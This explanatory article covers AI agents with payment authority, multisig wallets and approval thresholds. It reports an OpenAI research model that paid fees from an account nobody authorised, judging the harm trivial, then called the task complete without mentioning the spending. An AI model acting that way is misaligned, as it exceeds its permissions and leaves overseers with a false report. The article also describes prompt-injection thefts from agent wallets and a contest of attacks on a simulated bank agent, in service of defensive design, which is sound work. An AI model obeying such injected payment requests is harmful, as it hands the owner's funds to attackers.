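# Giving AI agents payment authority through multi-signature wallets and approval thresholds

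## What does it mean to give an AI agent payment authority?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions, such as searching a database, running a program or filling in a form, without a person carrying out each step. It has payment authority when one of those tools can move money. It may pay for data, rent computing power or renew a software licence with funds that belong to the person or firm that set it the task. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) uses the power to create or discharge obligations as the test. A simple script with access to a wallet may meet that test, while a portfolio assistant that only explains a risk report does not.

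Owners have to decide how much of this power to hand over. Gong argues for "bounded autonomy", in which the aim is to widen the range of payments an agent can safely make, and the agent's discretion matters only as far as it serves that aim. The commonly used bounds are requiring other people's signatures and limiting payment amounts.

Suppose an eight-person market-research firm has an agent that gathers material for its reports. On a typical working day, the agent sends 400 requests to paid data services at two cents each, for a total of $8. A few times a month, it buys a dataset for about $40. Once a year, a software licence comes up for renewal at $3,000. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, in which a marketing agency gave an agent a sample campaign for a protein bar and approved a budget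 for it. The agent made nine payments to buy social media research from one provider and eight images from another.

### Keys, signatures and wallets

Most of the tools for sharing payment authority come from cryptocurrency, where whoever knows a secret number controls the money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each checking new entries against the same rules. An ordinary account on a blockchain has an address and a pair of keys. The private key is a very large random number that the owner keeps secret. Software computes the public key from the private key, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

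To make a payment, the owner's software writes a message M naming the payer, the recipient and the amount, then signs it with the private key k to produce a digital signature, s = Sign(k, M). Any computer on the network can then use the public key K to evaluate Verify(K, M, s), which returns true only if somebody used k to sign exactly that M. If anyone changes a digit of the amount afterwards, the check fails.

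A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys and produces the signatures. The money is an entry on the ledger. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) therefore calls signing power a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has the key controls the funds, much as whoever has a banknote can spend it. A valid signature is evidence that somebody used the key, but not of who used it or whether they understood the payment. If a fraudster persuades an agent to pay the wrong party, the agent's signature is still valid.

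A smart account is a wallet that runs as a program on the blockchain. It can enforce rules on who may spend what, so one key need not control all the money. If the rules require a set number of listed key holders to sign before it pays, the account is a multi-signature wallet.

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. Circle issues the most common one, USDC, which tracks the dollar. The research firm can therefore budget in dollars and ignore bitcoin's price swings.

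Stablecoin payments lack the dispute process that card payments have. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card can claim the money back from the merchant's bank, although deadlines apply and the cardholder may lose. A blockchain has no institution in the path of the payment that can do this. Algithami explains that once the network has settled a transaction, nobody can reverse it without breaking the assumptions that let the network's computers agree on the ledger. A recipient can choose to send the money back in a new payment, but a thief won't. Checks on a stablecoin payment therefore need to happen before it is signed, whereas some checks on a card payment can wait until the statement arrives.

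### Payments of a few cents

Checking before every signature is hard because agents pay for much of what they buy by the request, not by annual licence. The best-known protocol for such payments is x402, named after the web's code 402, "Payment Required", which was reserved by the web's designers and long went unused. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out the steps. The agent's software requests a paid resource, and the server returns code 402 with its price and terms. The agent's wallet signs a payment on those terms, and the software sends the request again with the signed payment attached. The server verifies the payment, usually through an intermediary called a facilitator, which also submits it to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. The server then delivers the resource. Neither side needs an account with the other. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created x402 in 2025 and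 has since handed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open technical projects. The foundation that now runs the protocol opened in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa and Mastercard, and intends the protocol to carry card payments as well as stablecoins.

Current cards are poorly suited to such purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard American online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, at which the research firm's $8 of daily data requests would incur about $120 in fees. Card networks also authorise each purchase separately, even when an agent holds the card credentials, and this overhead adds up across many small payments, as Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents. Sellers can reduce both problems by batching payments. In the Mastercard demonstration, the merchant could collect signed vouchers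 and redeem them together later.

Batching doesn't reduce the work for a human who has to approve each purchase before it happens. If someone at the research firm spent ten seconds on each of the 400 requests, they would spend 67 minutes a day approving $8 of purchases. Few firms would keep that up, and the reviewer probably wouldn't be checking carefully by the last request.

The protocol has no such pause. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) observes that the agent signs a payment and the facilitator broadcasts it with no review in between, which leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. That is true of the exchange between buyer and seller, but the buyer's wallet can still refuse to sign, or wait for a person, after it receives the price. Hodge also notes that these payments are small enough to avoid nearly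 every alarm based on value and frequent enough to trigger nearly every alarm based on count, so monitoring rules written for human customers fit them poorly.

How much agents really spend this way is hard to say. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, went through a very similar body of payments, 136.7 million of them between September 2025 and June 2026. The total value was $44.1 million, or about 32 cents a payment. They then traced where the money went:

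| What the ledger shows | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Wallets paying themselves, or closed loops that no money leaves | 21.2% |
| Payments inside a group of linked wallets | 63.8% |
| Payments to a party outside any group they could identify | 15.0% |

An operator can inflate the count almost for free because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments at roughly $356,000. They are cautious about the middle row because a company managing wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern honestly, so their bounds on independent trade are wide, from $188,000 to $20.3 million.

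Hodge started from a larger total, $52.7 million across three blockchains since May 2025, and tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The true share could be higher, because both of Hodge's tests count a payer that keeps paying one fixed price as a script. They would misclassify the research firm's agent, with its 400 identical two-cent requests. Hodge accepts that the method may undercount agents for this reason.

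The sums are small on any of these readings. The Chainalysis figure for payments under ten cents also needs care, because it presumably includes much of the traffic that Ling and colleagues consider manufactured. Sellers charge by the call, often a fraction of a cent, and that pricing is a better reason to expect many tiny payments than the number of payments recorded on the ledger so far.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

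People who design these wallets use "threshold" for two unrelated things. A signature threshold is the number of signers required before the wallet pays. If the research firm's agent, owner and bookkeeper each have a key and any two of them can authorize a payment by signing, the signature threshold is two out of three (the general form is m-of-n). An approval threshold is the amount of money, such as $200, above which a payment waits for a human decision.

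Either can exist without the other. A two-out-of-three wallet with no rule about amounts demands two signatures for a two-cent data request just as it does for the $3,000 licence. A company card with one holder can have an approval threshold and no co-signer at all. A smart account can combine them, so that the agent's signature is enough up to $200 and any larger payment needs two of the three keys. (The cryptographers' term "threshold signature", for a single signature that several holders of key shares produce together, belongs with the count of signers.)

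The approval threshold can be set anywhere from zero, where a person must approve every payment, to more than the wallet's balance, where no payment needs a person's approval.

### Four arrangements, from least freedom to most

In the most cautious setup, a human approves every payment. The agent finds the dataset and fills in the recipient and the amount, and the firm's owner signs. Because the agent has no key, an attacker who fools it can only put a bad proposal in front of the owner, who may not notice the problem. Safe, which makes a widely used smart account, documents this setup for agents and rates it the most secure of those it offers, though not the fastest. By Gong's test, the agent still has some authority, because it materially shapes the transaction even though it cannot complete it.

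Under joint signing, the agent has its own key, and the wallet requires signatures from both the agent and a human, such as the bookkeeper. This saves the human no work, because someone must still attend to each payment, but a thief who steals the bookkeeper's key cannot pay without the agent's signature too. The software around the agent can withhold that signature when the recipient is unfamiliar. If the wallet has only these two keys and needs both, losing either one freezes the money. Adding the owner's key and requiring any two of the three solves this, but it also lets the two humans pay without the agent.

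A second signature does not have to come from a human. Safe also describes a wallet whose signers are all agents, which approve and execute one another's transactions. Such a wallet can have a high signature threshold without any human oversight.

With a spending limit, an agent can spend up to a set amount on its own and must ask for approval above it. At a $200 approval threshold, the research firm's agent can pay for data requests and $40 datasets unattended, but must ask the owner to approve the licence. Safe offers a version in which an agent draws on a treasury up to a spending limit, and describes it as fast with "a good amount of security". Zhang and colleagues distinguish several ways to put such authority on a blockchain. A contract can restrict which operations the agent may call. A token allowance can cap what the agent draws from an account it does not otherwise control. A smart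 account can check each payment against its own records, such as the total spent so far. Tracking the total matters because a rule that checks only single payments would allow a hundred payments of $199, or $19,900 in all, without anyone's approval. An approval threshold therefore also needs a period cap, which limits total spending within a day or a month.

At the far end, the agent is the only signer, as Lobstar Wilde was when it mistakenly sent a stranger a large holding of tokens. Grigera Naón describes a similar arrangement that is common practice, in which a developer puts some USDC into an agent's wallet and the agent pays as it works, without asking about each purchase. Where no other rule applies, the balance is the limit. If the research firm loads $100 and the agent goes wrong, the firm loses at most $100, which may be a sensible risk for two-cent requests. This protection only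 works if somebody decides each time whether to add more money. According to Chainalysis, about 90% of the active wallets that qualified for its count received another deposit within 30 days. If a person reviews the spending before each deposit, refilling the wallet is a crude form of approval, but if a script does it whenever the balance runs low, an agent that has gone wrong can keep spending until the account behind the script is empty.

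## Why not rely on the agent's own judgement?

If an agent is the only signer and no rule limits it, the wallet is only as safe as the model's decisions. Owners may accept this because it takes up nobody's time and models keep improving. But agents have already misspent money. Some mistook the amount they were sending. In other cases, an outsider talked the agent into a payment or took over its controls. In at least one case, a model concluded that it could spend money nobody had allowed it to spend.

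### A misread balance

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the agent Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 with $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged from it online. When one of them asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, the agent sent its entire holding of the token.

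Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit, so Pash started a new one. The new session recovered the routine of giving tokens away from saved files and old conversation logs, but not the fact that the wallet already held 52 million of them. The agent bought about $300 worth, then checked the balance and treated all of it as the new purchase. Subtracting the balance from before the purchase would have given the right number.

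Pash's account includes no decimal error, though outsiders guessed that a misplaced decimal point caused the transfer. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put the transfer at 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which would fit that guess, but the ratio depends on the token's price and could be anywhere from about 800 to 1,400.

The same uncertainty about price explains why reports of the loss run from $250,000 to about $450,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* valued the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and at more than $420,000 later. SolanaFloor valued them at $441,000 at the time of transfer. All these figures multiply 52 million tokens by the price of far smaller trades. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only about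 $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for 5% of the supply at once. That sum, between 9% and 16% of the reported values, is a better guide to what Pash could have raised in a quick sale.

An approval threshold of $1,000 would have stopped the transfer at any of these valuations. Infobae noted that the agent had no transfer limits or staged approvals, which are standard in banking and automated trading. A list of approved recipients would have helped little, since the agent routinely paid strangers.

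### Persuasion and hijacked controls

In March 2025 aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth about $100,000. The money came from what its operators called a simulation wallet, which they used to build model portfolios but held real funds. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the maintainer blamed unauthorised access to the agent's control dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block thought the attacker had apparently manipulated it as well, but no detailed technical account was available.

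The difference affects what would have prevented the loss. If the maintainer is right, someone else was giving the orders, and a model with better judgement might still have carried them out. A limit enforced by the wallet could have reduced the loss, as long as whoever controlled the dashboard could not also raise the limit.

Bankr, a trading platform whose agent carries out orders typed in ordinary language, offers a clearer case of persuasion. In May 2026 an outsider's message on X led Bankr's agent and Grok, xAI's chatbot, to transfer 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. It traced the loss to the way the AI systems interpreted the message and found no flaw in the blockchain programs involved. In a second case that month, an attacker got into 14 wallets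 on the platform. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reported that Bankr paused transactions and promised to reimburse the users in full.

### Judgement in place of permission

In a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a model spent funds without permission even though nobody had deceived it. On 26 June, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype trading app. The task included putting the app's code on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, which requires a fee in test tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes the company as saying that it also had not given the model permission to spend from an account it found by itself. The model tried to get free test tokens, failed, and paid the fees from somebody else's account.

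The model's reasoning is more worrying than the sum, which was trivial because Sepolia tokens have no value outside testing. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes logs in which the model considered whether it had permission, then cited the tokens' lack of cash value as part of its justification. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its estimate of the harm for the owner's consent. A model that reasons this way about worthless tokens might reason the same way about a two-cent payment, or about a $40 dataset that it expects its owner to want. One incident on a test network is not enough to establish whether it would do so with real money.

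The model reported the task as complete but did not mention the spending. OpenAI found the spending three months later, on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs. An owner who relies on an agent's own summary to review its spending could also miss a payment, so the review should start from the ledger or the account statement.

A spending limit on the owner's wallet would not have prevented this incident, because the money came from a wallet the owner did not control. OpenAI instead added safeguards against live internet access in similar tests, along with monitoring that alerts security staff if a model goes online without permission.

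### The argument for rules outside the model

The models in these cases went wrong in largely different ways. Better bookkeeping would have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, resistance to manipulation would have helped Bankr, and the OpenAI model needed to be more careful not to act without other people's permission. An owner who relies on the agent's judgement needs it to get all three right on every payment.

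*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component. The model may request any action, but a separate program, which the model cannot alter, checks each request against a written policy and either carries it out or refuses. For payments, this program is a policy engine. If the policy allows only payments of up to $200 to five named sellers, the engine refuses to send $3,000 to a stranger, whether the request resulted from a misread balance, a fraudster or the model's own reasoning.

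The paper's case against relying on the model is based largely on experience. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately misleading inputs, and attackers kept getting past the defences. The same has happened with language models, and attackers haven't had to work much harder. Operating systems handle a similar problem by controlling which files and devices each program can reach, since any program may misbehave. According to the paper, a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the outer controls, but security should not depend on good behaviour alone.

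Every payment must pass through the check before the money moves, and the agent must have no way to change the check's rules or go around them. The second requirement is demanding because, under the paper's approach, designers assume that the model may attack the check too. If the research firm's agent could edit the file that contains its $200 limit, the limit would be only another instruction to the agent.

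The paper's eleven case studies deal mostly with leaked data, along with hijacked accounts and commands run without permission. They support the general design, but none concerns a payment agent, so they don't show how much a fixed check adds when the agent's tool moves money.

### The APort Vault experiment

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured this by giving the same attacks to the same models with and without a check. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, run between March and August 2026, in which people tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money against its policy. After removing empty entries and a few that contained personal information, Uchibeke had 4,371 attempts from 1,128 sessions. Each session was one participant's independent try at the bank.

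Uchibeke then replayed the attempts to 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some runs used only the attacker's final message and others used the whole sequence of messages. In one condition, any transfer the model requested went ahead. In the other, a program first checked each request against the policy and blocked any it did not allow. Prompts, tools and model settings were the same in both. Nearly 226,000 runs finished.

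Each attempt belonged to one of five policies, which the contest called levels:

| Level | What the policy allowed | Runs with a payment request, no check | Runs that paid, with the check | Requests the check refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% | 1,904 | 16 |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% | 553 | 106 |
| 3 | One recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 0.1% | 3 | 2 |
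| 4 | One recipient, up to $1,000, with caps and an audit code | 79.4% | 24,814 | 79 |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% | 0 | 9,385 |

The main comparison uses Levels 2 to 4, where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade the rest. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs (about one in 550) sent money to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of 69,297 with it. Some combinations of model and attack ran in only one condition, but the difference remains in the 68,970 pairs of runs that match exactly, which had 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions (in 25,362 and 25,420 of those runs), so the check prevented forbidden payments without making the models more cautious.

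The check allowed payments in 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4, so the zero did not come from refusing everything. It was also quick. Uchibeke cites an earlier measurement of 53 milliseconds for a typical check, while whole runs typically took 8 to 67 seconds, depending on the model.

Level 5 needs separate treatment because its prompt instructed the model to call the payment tool and stated that a guard would intercept the call. The 5,362 runs that paid without a guard are therefore weak evidence about the models' judgement. With the guard in place, no run could pay, because the policy contained no permission to pay anyone.

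#### How sure is the zero?

Uchibeke puts an upper bound on how often forbidden payments get through, since seeing none in testing does not prove that the rate is zero. Let p be the chance that an attacker's session leads to at least one forbidden payment despite the check. The Level 2 to 4 results cover 790 sessions. If sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no forbidden payment in any of them is (1 − p)^790. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/790, or 0.38%. If the true rate were higher, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing no forbidden payments in 790 sessions.

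The 0.38% bound counts sessions rather than runs, because many runs are the same person's messages sent to different models and tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 69,297 runs as independent would give a much smaller bound, 0.0043%. Without the check, the 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of the 790 sessions (3.0%), and one session produced 67 of them. The check reduced the share of sessions with a forbidden payment from 3.0% to between zero and 0.38%.

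The bound covers attackers and conditions like those in the contest, but not an owner who puts the wrong address on the list of permitted recipients. Checking an address against that list is deterministic, so the remaining risk lies mainly in software faults, policy mistakes and ways around the check.

#### Limits of the experiment

Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, and designed, ran and analysed the test. A script read the main outcome from the recorded transfers, so it did not depend on anyone's opinion. Uchibeke released the run data and the scoring code, so others can recount the results. At Level 4, the tested version required a code that the company's published rules do not enforce, so that result does not carry over directly to the published version.

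The bank was simulated, and the attackers were contestants playing for small prizes. They wrote their messages for the contest's agent, and nobody adapted them to each of the 14 models. A determined thief could do that, so 140 may understate how often unchecked models would fail.

Because every run began with an attack, the experiment gives no estimate of how often such a check would block legitimate purchases. The check allowed 99.3% of the requests it examined at Levels 2 to 4, but Uchibeke declines to treat this as a measure of usefulness. If a check wrongly refused one in fifty of the research firm's data requests, it would interrupt the agent eight times a day.

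The evidence is also much stronger for rules about recipients than for rules about amounts. Of the 187 requests the check refused at Levels 2 to 4, 148 named a forbidden recipient, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 broke a spending limit and nine lacked an audit code. Level 3, which had the strictest rules on amounts, barely tested the check because the models made only six payment requests there in the checked condition. Lobstar Wilde got the amount wrong, and APort Vault provides little evidence on how well limits would catch such mistakes in practice.

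### Five models with no failures

Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4, even without the check. An owner could reasonably ask why it isn't enough to choose one of those five.

Uchibeke gives three replies. First, under attack, all 14 models requested payments in 33% to 40% of runs on a common set of prompts. The five differed only in that their requests happened to name permitted recipients. Second, a model's behaviour at Level 1, where any recipient was allowed, did not predict whether it would fail at the stricter levels. Third, a contest with a small prize pool does not show the most that attackers can do.

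The reply about request rates is weaker than it looks because most of the requests came at Level 4, where the prompt told the agent to make documented transfers to the one approved recipient. A model that did so was arguably following instructions, and an owner would want it to name only permitted recipients.

The failures are a better reason for doubt. One group of 103 related attempts, from eight sessions, accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. The group worked on seven models and failed on the other seven, so a model with a clean record may have done little more than resist one trick. No single attack at these levels succeeded against more than five models. An owner who switched models after an attack would therefore probably escape that attack, but would have no assurance about the next one.

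Statistics alone cannot distinguish a model with no failures from a check with no failures. Each of the five models faced attacks from nearly all the same sessions, so the 3/790 calculation would also give each of them a bound of about 0.38%. That bound is less trustworthy for the models, because picking the five best of 14 after seeing the results favours lucky ones. The check's result is also easier to explain, because anyone can read the rule that blocks an unlisted address, and that rule stays the same when the developer updates the model. Nobody can yet confirm from a model's weights that it will never pay a stranger. The owner can still choose a resistant model and add a check, which takes a small fraction of a second.

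### What fixed rules leave undecided

All 25,370 payments that passed the check at Levels 2 to 4 followed messages from people trying to get money out of the bank. Uchibeke judged only whether the recipient was permitted, not whether the payment was legitimate. The research firm would have the same gap. A list of approved sellers would stop a fraudster from diverting the $3,000 licence fee to an unknown account, but it would not stop the agent from buying the same $40 dataset five times or paying an approved seller for data that nobody needs. A cap on total spending would limit this waste but would not detect it.

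*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user wanted. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that fixed rules are insufficient for agents because whether an action is appropriate often depends on context the rules cannot express. It proposes combining firm enforcement with policies that take context into account. But software that can interpret context may also be misled by it. For payments, a sensible arrangement is to let such software refuse a purchase or refer it to a person, but not override the fixed limits.

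An agent's own memory is also a poor source for payment rules. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the software around it replaces older messages with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested payment permissions that a model wrote after such a summary. The user had named the correct payee, but the agent had also read a notice containing an attacker's account, and the summary recorded both. Permissions written from the summary allowed payments to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while those written from the user's own words never did.

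In a further test, an agent acting on the permissions from the summary completed the wrong transfer in 33 of 80 episodes. With the stricter permissions, it attempted the transfer 34 times, and the check blocked every attempt. Permissions based only on the user's latest message did not restrict who could be paid in any session. The check ran outside the model in all these tests, but it protected the money only when the permissions came from the user's original request. The research firm's owner should therefore write the list of sellers and the limits before the agent starts work, and store them where neither the agent nor its summaries can change them.

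## How does a wallet shared by an agent and human co-signers work?

One way to keep payment rules out of an agent's control is to build them into the wallet that holds the money. Suppose the research firm moves its funds into a Safe smart account with three keys, one each for the agent, the owner and the bookkeeper, and sets the signature threshold at two. The agent can request payment of the $3,000 licence fee, but the money doesn't move until the owner or the bookkeeper also signs.

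### One payment, from proposal to execution

The wallet's program stores the signature threshold and a list of addresses, one for each key holder, on the blockchain. Safe calls the key holders "owners", whether or not the money belongs to them, and allows any threshold from one up to the number of owners. Unlike an ordinary account, the wallet has no private key of its own, so its program determines which transactions to carry out.

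When the licence comes up for renewal, the agent's software drafts a transaction. Its main fields are a destination address, an amount of ETH and instructions for that address. Because the firm pays in USDC, the destination is the program that keeps the USDC accounts, the amount of ETH is zero, and the instructions contain the seller's address and the amount, $3,000. A co-signer therefore has to read the instructions to see who is being paid and how much.

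The software then reduces the draft to a hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any part of the draft changes. George and Meissner's *Safe*, the wallet program's source code, builds the hash from all the fields above plus the fee settings, the wallet's own address, the blockchain's identification number and a sequence number called a nonce. A signature on this hash is valid for one payment from one wallet on one blockchain. Nobody can use it to collect the licence fee twice, because the program adds one to the nonce after each transaction.

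The agent signs the hash and sends the draft and signature to Safe's Transaction Service, a web service that holds proposals while people consider them. As Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* explains, the proposal then appears in a queue in the wallet's app, where the bookkeeper can sign it with a click. Collecting signatures this way incurs no network fee because nothing has reached the blockchain yet.

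Once there are two signatures, somebody submits them with the payment details. The program recomputes the hash from those details, then checks that each signature is valid and comes from a current key holder, and that there are enough of them to meet the threshold. The signatures must be in order of the signers' addresses, which makes duplicates easy to detect. If every check passes, the program makes the payment. Otherwise, it cancels the transaction. Anyone may submit the signatures, because altering the payment would invalidate them. If the bookkeeper submits them, that can also count as the bookkeeper's approval.

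The program accepts only the next number in the sequence, so payment 12 cannot go through before payment 11. If the bookkeeper has doubts about payment 11, all later payments wait. The signers can clear the delay by approving a different transaction with the same number, because only one of the two can ever execute. OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security company, advises signers who see two proposals with the same number to check that someone is deliberately replacing a transaction.

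The hash contains no expiry date, either. If the bookkeeper signs a payment in March and the wallet has not reached that payment's number by June, the signature still works in June. The bookkeeper can't withdraw it, so to cancel it the firm has to use the number for another transaction or remove the bookkeeper's key from the list of signers.

### How many keys, and in whose hands

Let a be the number of keys that agents hold, h the number that humans hold and m the signature threshold. Agents cannot pay alone if a < m. Humans can pay without any agent's help, and can also vote an agent off the list, if h ≥ m. A wallet that satisfies both conditions has

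a < m ≤ h,

which is possible only if humans hold more keys than agents do.

Fewer people review a payment than the threshold suggests. An agent normally signs any payment it proposes, even one a fraudster has talked it into, so its signature is not an independent check. If all the agents sign, only m − a humans must agree, which is one person in the firm's 2-of-3 wallet.

Safe recommends 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 for a wallet with an agent among its signers. It wants the threshold to be at least two, so that a human always takes part, and lower than the number of keys, so that the wallet survives a lost key. In the following table, the agent has one key and humans have the rest:

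| Wallet | Human keys (h) | Humans who must sign with the agent (m − a) | Can humans pay without the agent? | After the loss of one human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 1 | No | Nobody can pay |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | The other human and the agent can pay only together |
| 3-of-5 | 4 | 2 | Yes | The three other humans can pay without the agent |
| 5-of-7 | 6 | 4 | Yes | The five other humans can pay without the agent |

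The 2-of-2 wallet fails the second condition from the start. *Secure Multisig Best Practices* (engn33r, Piña and colleagues) advises against any wallet that needs every key, because the funds could be frozen.

The 2-of-3 wallet still works after a human key is lost, but it no longer satisfies h ≥ m. If the bookkeeper's key is lost, the owner needs the agent's signature even to add a new bookkeeper's key. The firm should replace a lost key immediately, while the agent is still functioning and nobody has tampered with it.

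Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 doesn't help with this problem. In both wallets, the humans can lose only one key without becoming dependent on the agent, but the larger wallet needs two more people to approve each payment. An eight-person firm might do better with a 2-of-4 wallet, which adds a third human key and keeps the threshold at two. One person still approves each payment, and the humans keep control after losing a key.

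Counting a and h correctly takes care because the blockchain shows only addresses, not who or what controls them. Safe's *Signatures* explains that a program can also be a signer, with its own rules about what it approves. If the bookkeeper lets a second AI model use their key, that key counts toward a instead of h. The firm's wallet then has a = 2 and h = 1, and the two models together can spend everything without the owner.

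For agents that only propose payments, Safe's *Proposers* (updated in June 2026) describes a role that can draft transactions and submit fully signed ones, but cannot sign. With such an agent, a = 0, so m humans must approve each payment.

### The chance that a thief collects enough keys

Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising the agent's key, which sits on a server that is always online, and a 1% chance of compromising each human key. These numbers are only for illustration. If the agent signs alone, the chance of theft is 10%. In the 2-of-3 wallet the attacker needs two keys, and there are two ways to get them:

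- the agent's key and at least one human key: 0.10 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.199%
- both human keys but not the agent's: 0.90 × 0.01² = 0.009%

The total is about 0.21%, roughly 1/48 of the risk when an agent signs alone, assuming the three events are independent.

Theft isn't the only way to lose the money. Schneier on Security's *A Taxonomy of Access Control* sets out a scheme by the computer scientist Ittay Eyal, in which a key is safe if only its user has it, lost if nobody does, leaked if an attacker has it too, and stolen if only the attacker has it. A wallet can fail because an attacker holds too many keys or because its users hold too few. If each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, and nobody replaces lost keys, the same arithmetic gives the following risks:

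| Arrangement | Human approvals per payment | Chance of theft | Chance of a frozen wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent signs alone | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Agent only proposes, either of two humans signs | 1 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 0.10% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 0.21% | 0.73% |
| 2-of-4 | 1 | 0.32% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 0.006% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 0.0000015% | 0.38% |

The second and fourth rows show why it can help to give the agent a key. Both arrangements require one human approval per payment, but a thief can empty the wallet in the second row with a single stolen human key. The 2-of-3 wallet in the fourth row requires another key as well, which lowers the risk of theft by about nine tenths. Even a fairly insecure agent key reduces the risk this way, provided it can never pay by itself.

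Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, compared the possible rules for small sets of keys and found that, with three keys, requiring any two is best in many settings. More keys usually help, and Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, studied larger sets and found that adding a few easily lost credentials, such as a password with no backup, can make a wallet fail orders of magnitude less often. The best rule depends on how each key is likely to fail, but Safe's threshold counts the agent's key and the owner's key equally.

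*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) goes further and derives a formula for the best threshold. Let τ be the share of keys required (2/3 for a 2-of-3 wallet), p the chance that the user can still muster enough keys and q the chance that an attacker can. The user loses everything if the attacker alone has enough keys or if nobody does, and loses half on average if both do. The expected loss, as a share of the funds, is

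(1 − p) + pq/2.

The paper assumes that both chances fall as the threshold rises, with p = 1 − uτ²/2 and q = 1 − vτ²/2. (The letters u and v replace the paper's a and b, which would clash with the count of agent keys.) The loss is then smallest at

τ* = √((v − u)/(uv)).

This formula is a poor guide to an actual wallet. Substituting τ* back into the assumptions gives p = (1 + u/v)/2 and q = (3 − v/u)/2, so a user with a 95% chance of keeping access would face an attacker with a 94% chance of getting it. For keys as well protected as most people would want, the formula returns a value above 1, which in practice means requiring every key. The paper is more useful for its qualitative result that better protection against theft and better backups against loss both make a higher threshold practical.

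### Keys that fail together

The paper acknowledges that treating the user's and the attacker's chances as independent is a simplification. The table above depends on a similar assumption, which can produce very misleading results. The theft risk of one in 65 million in its last row is not believable for any wallet that people use from ordinary offices.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a single event, such as malware spreading through the firm's computers, exposes all the keys. The risk rises from 0.21% to about 0.71% for the 2-of-3 wallet and to 0.5% for the 5-of-7 wallet, which loses nearly all the benefit of its extra signers. Mouallem and Eyal mention a $600 million theft that resulted from one company's mismanagement of keys. According to engn33r and colleagues, keeping several keys on one device or in one place negates the benefit of having them. They recommend giving the keys to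 different people in different locations, using hardware from different manufacturers, and adding a signer from outside the organisation when a wallet holds a lot of money.

The agent's key may not be independent of the human keys, because someone has to run the server that holds it. If the research firm's owner runs that server, the owner can sign with both the agent's key and their own, and empty the 2-of-3 wallet without the bookkeeper. A thief who breaks into the owner's laptop might be able to do the same. The firm could have an outside contractor run the server, or at least make sure that nobody with a human key can read the agent's key.

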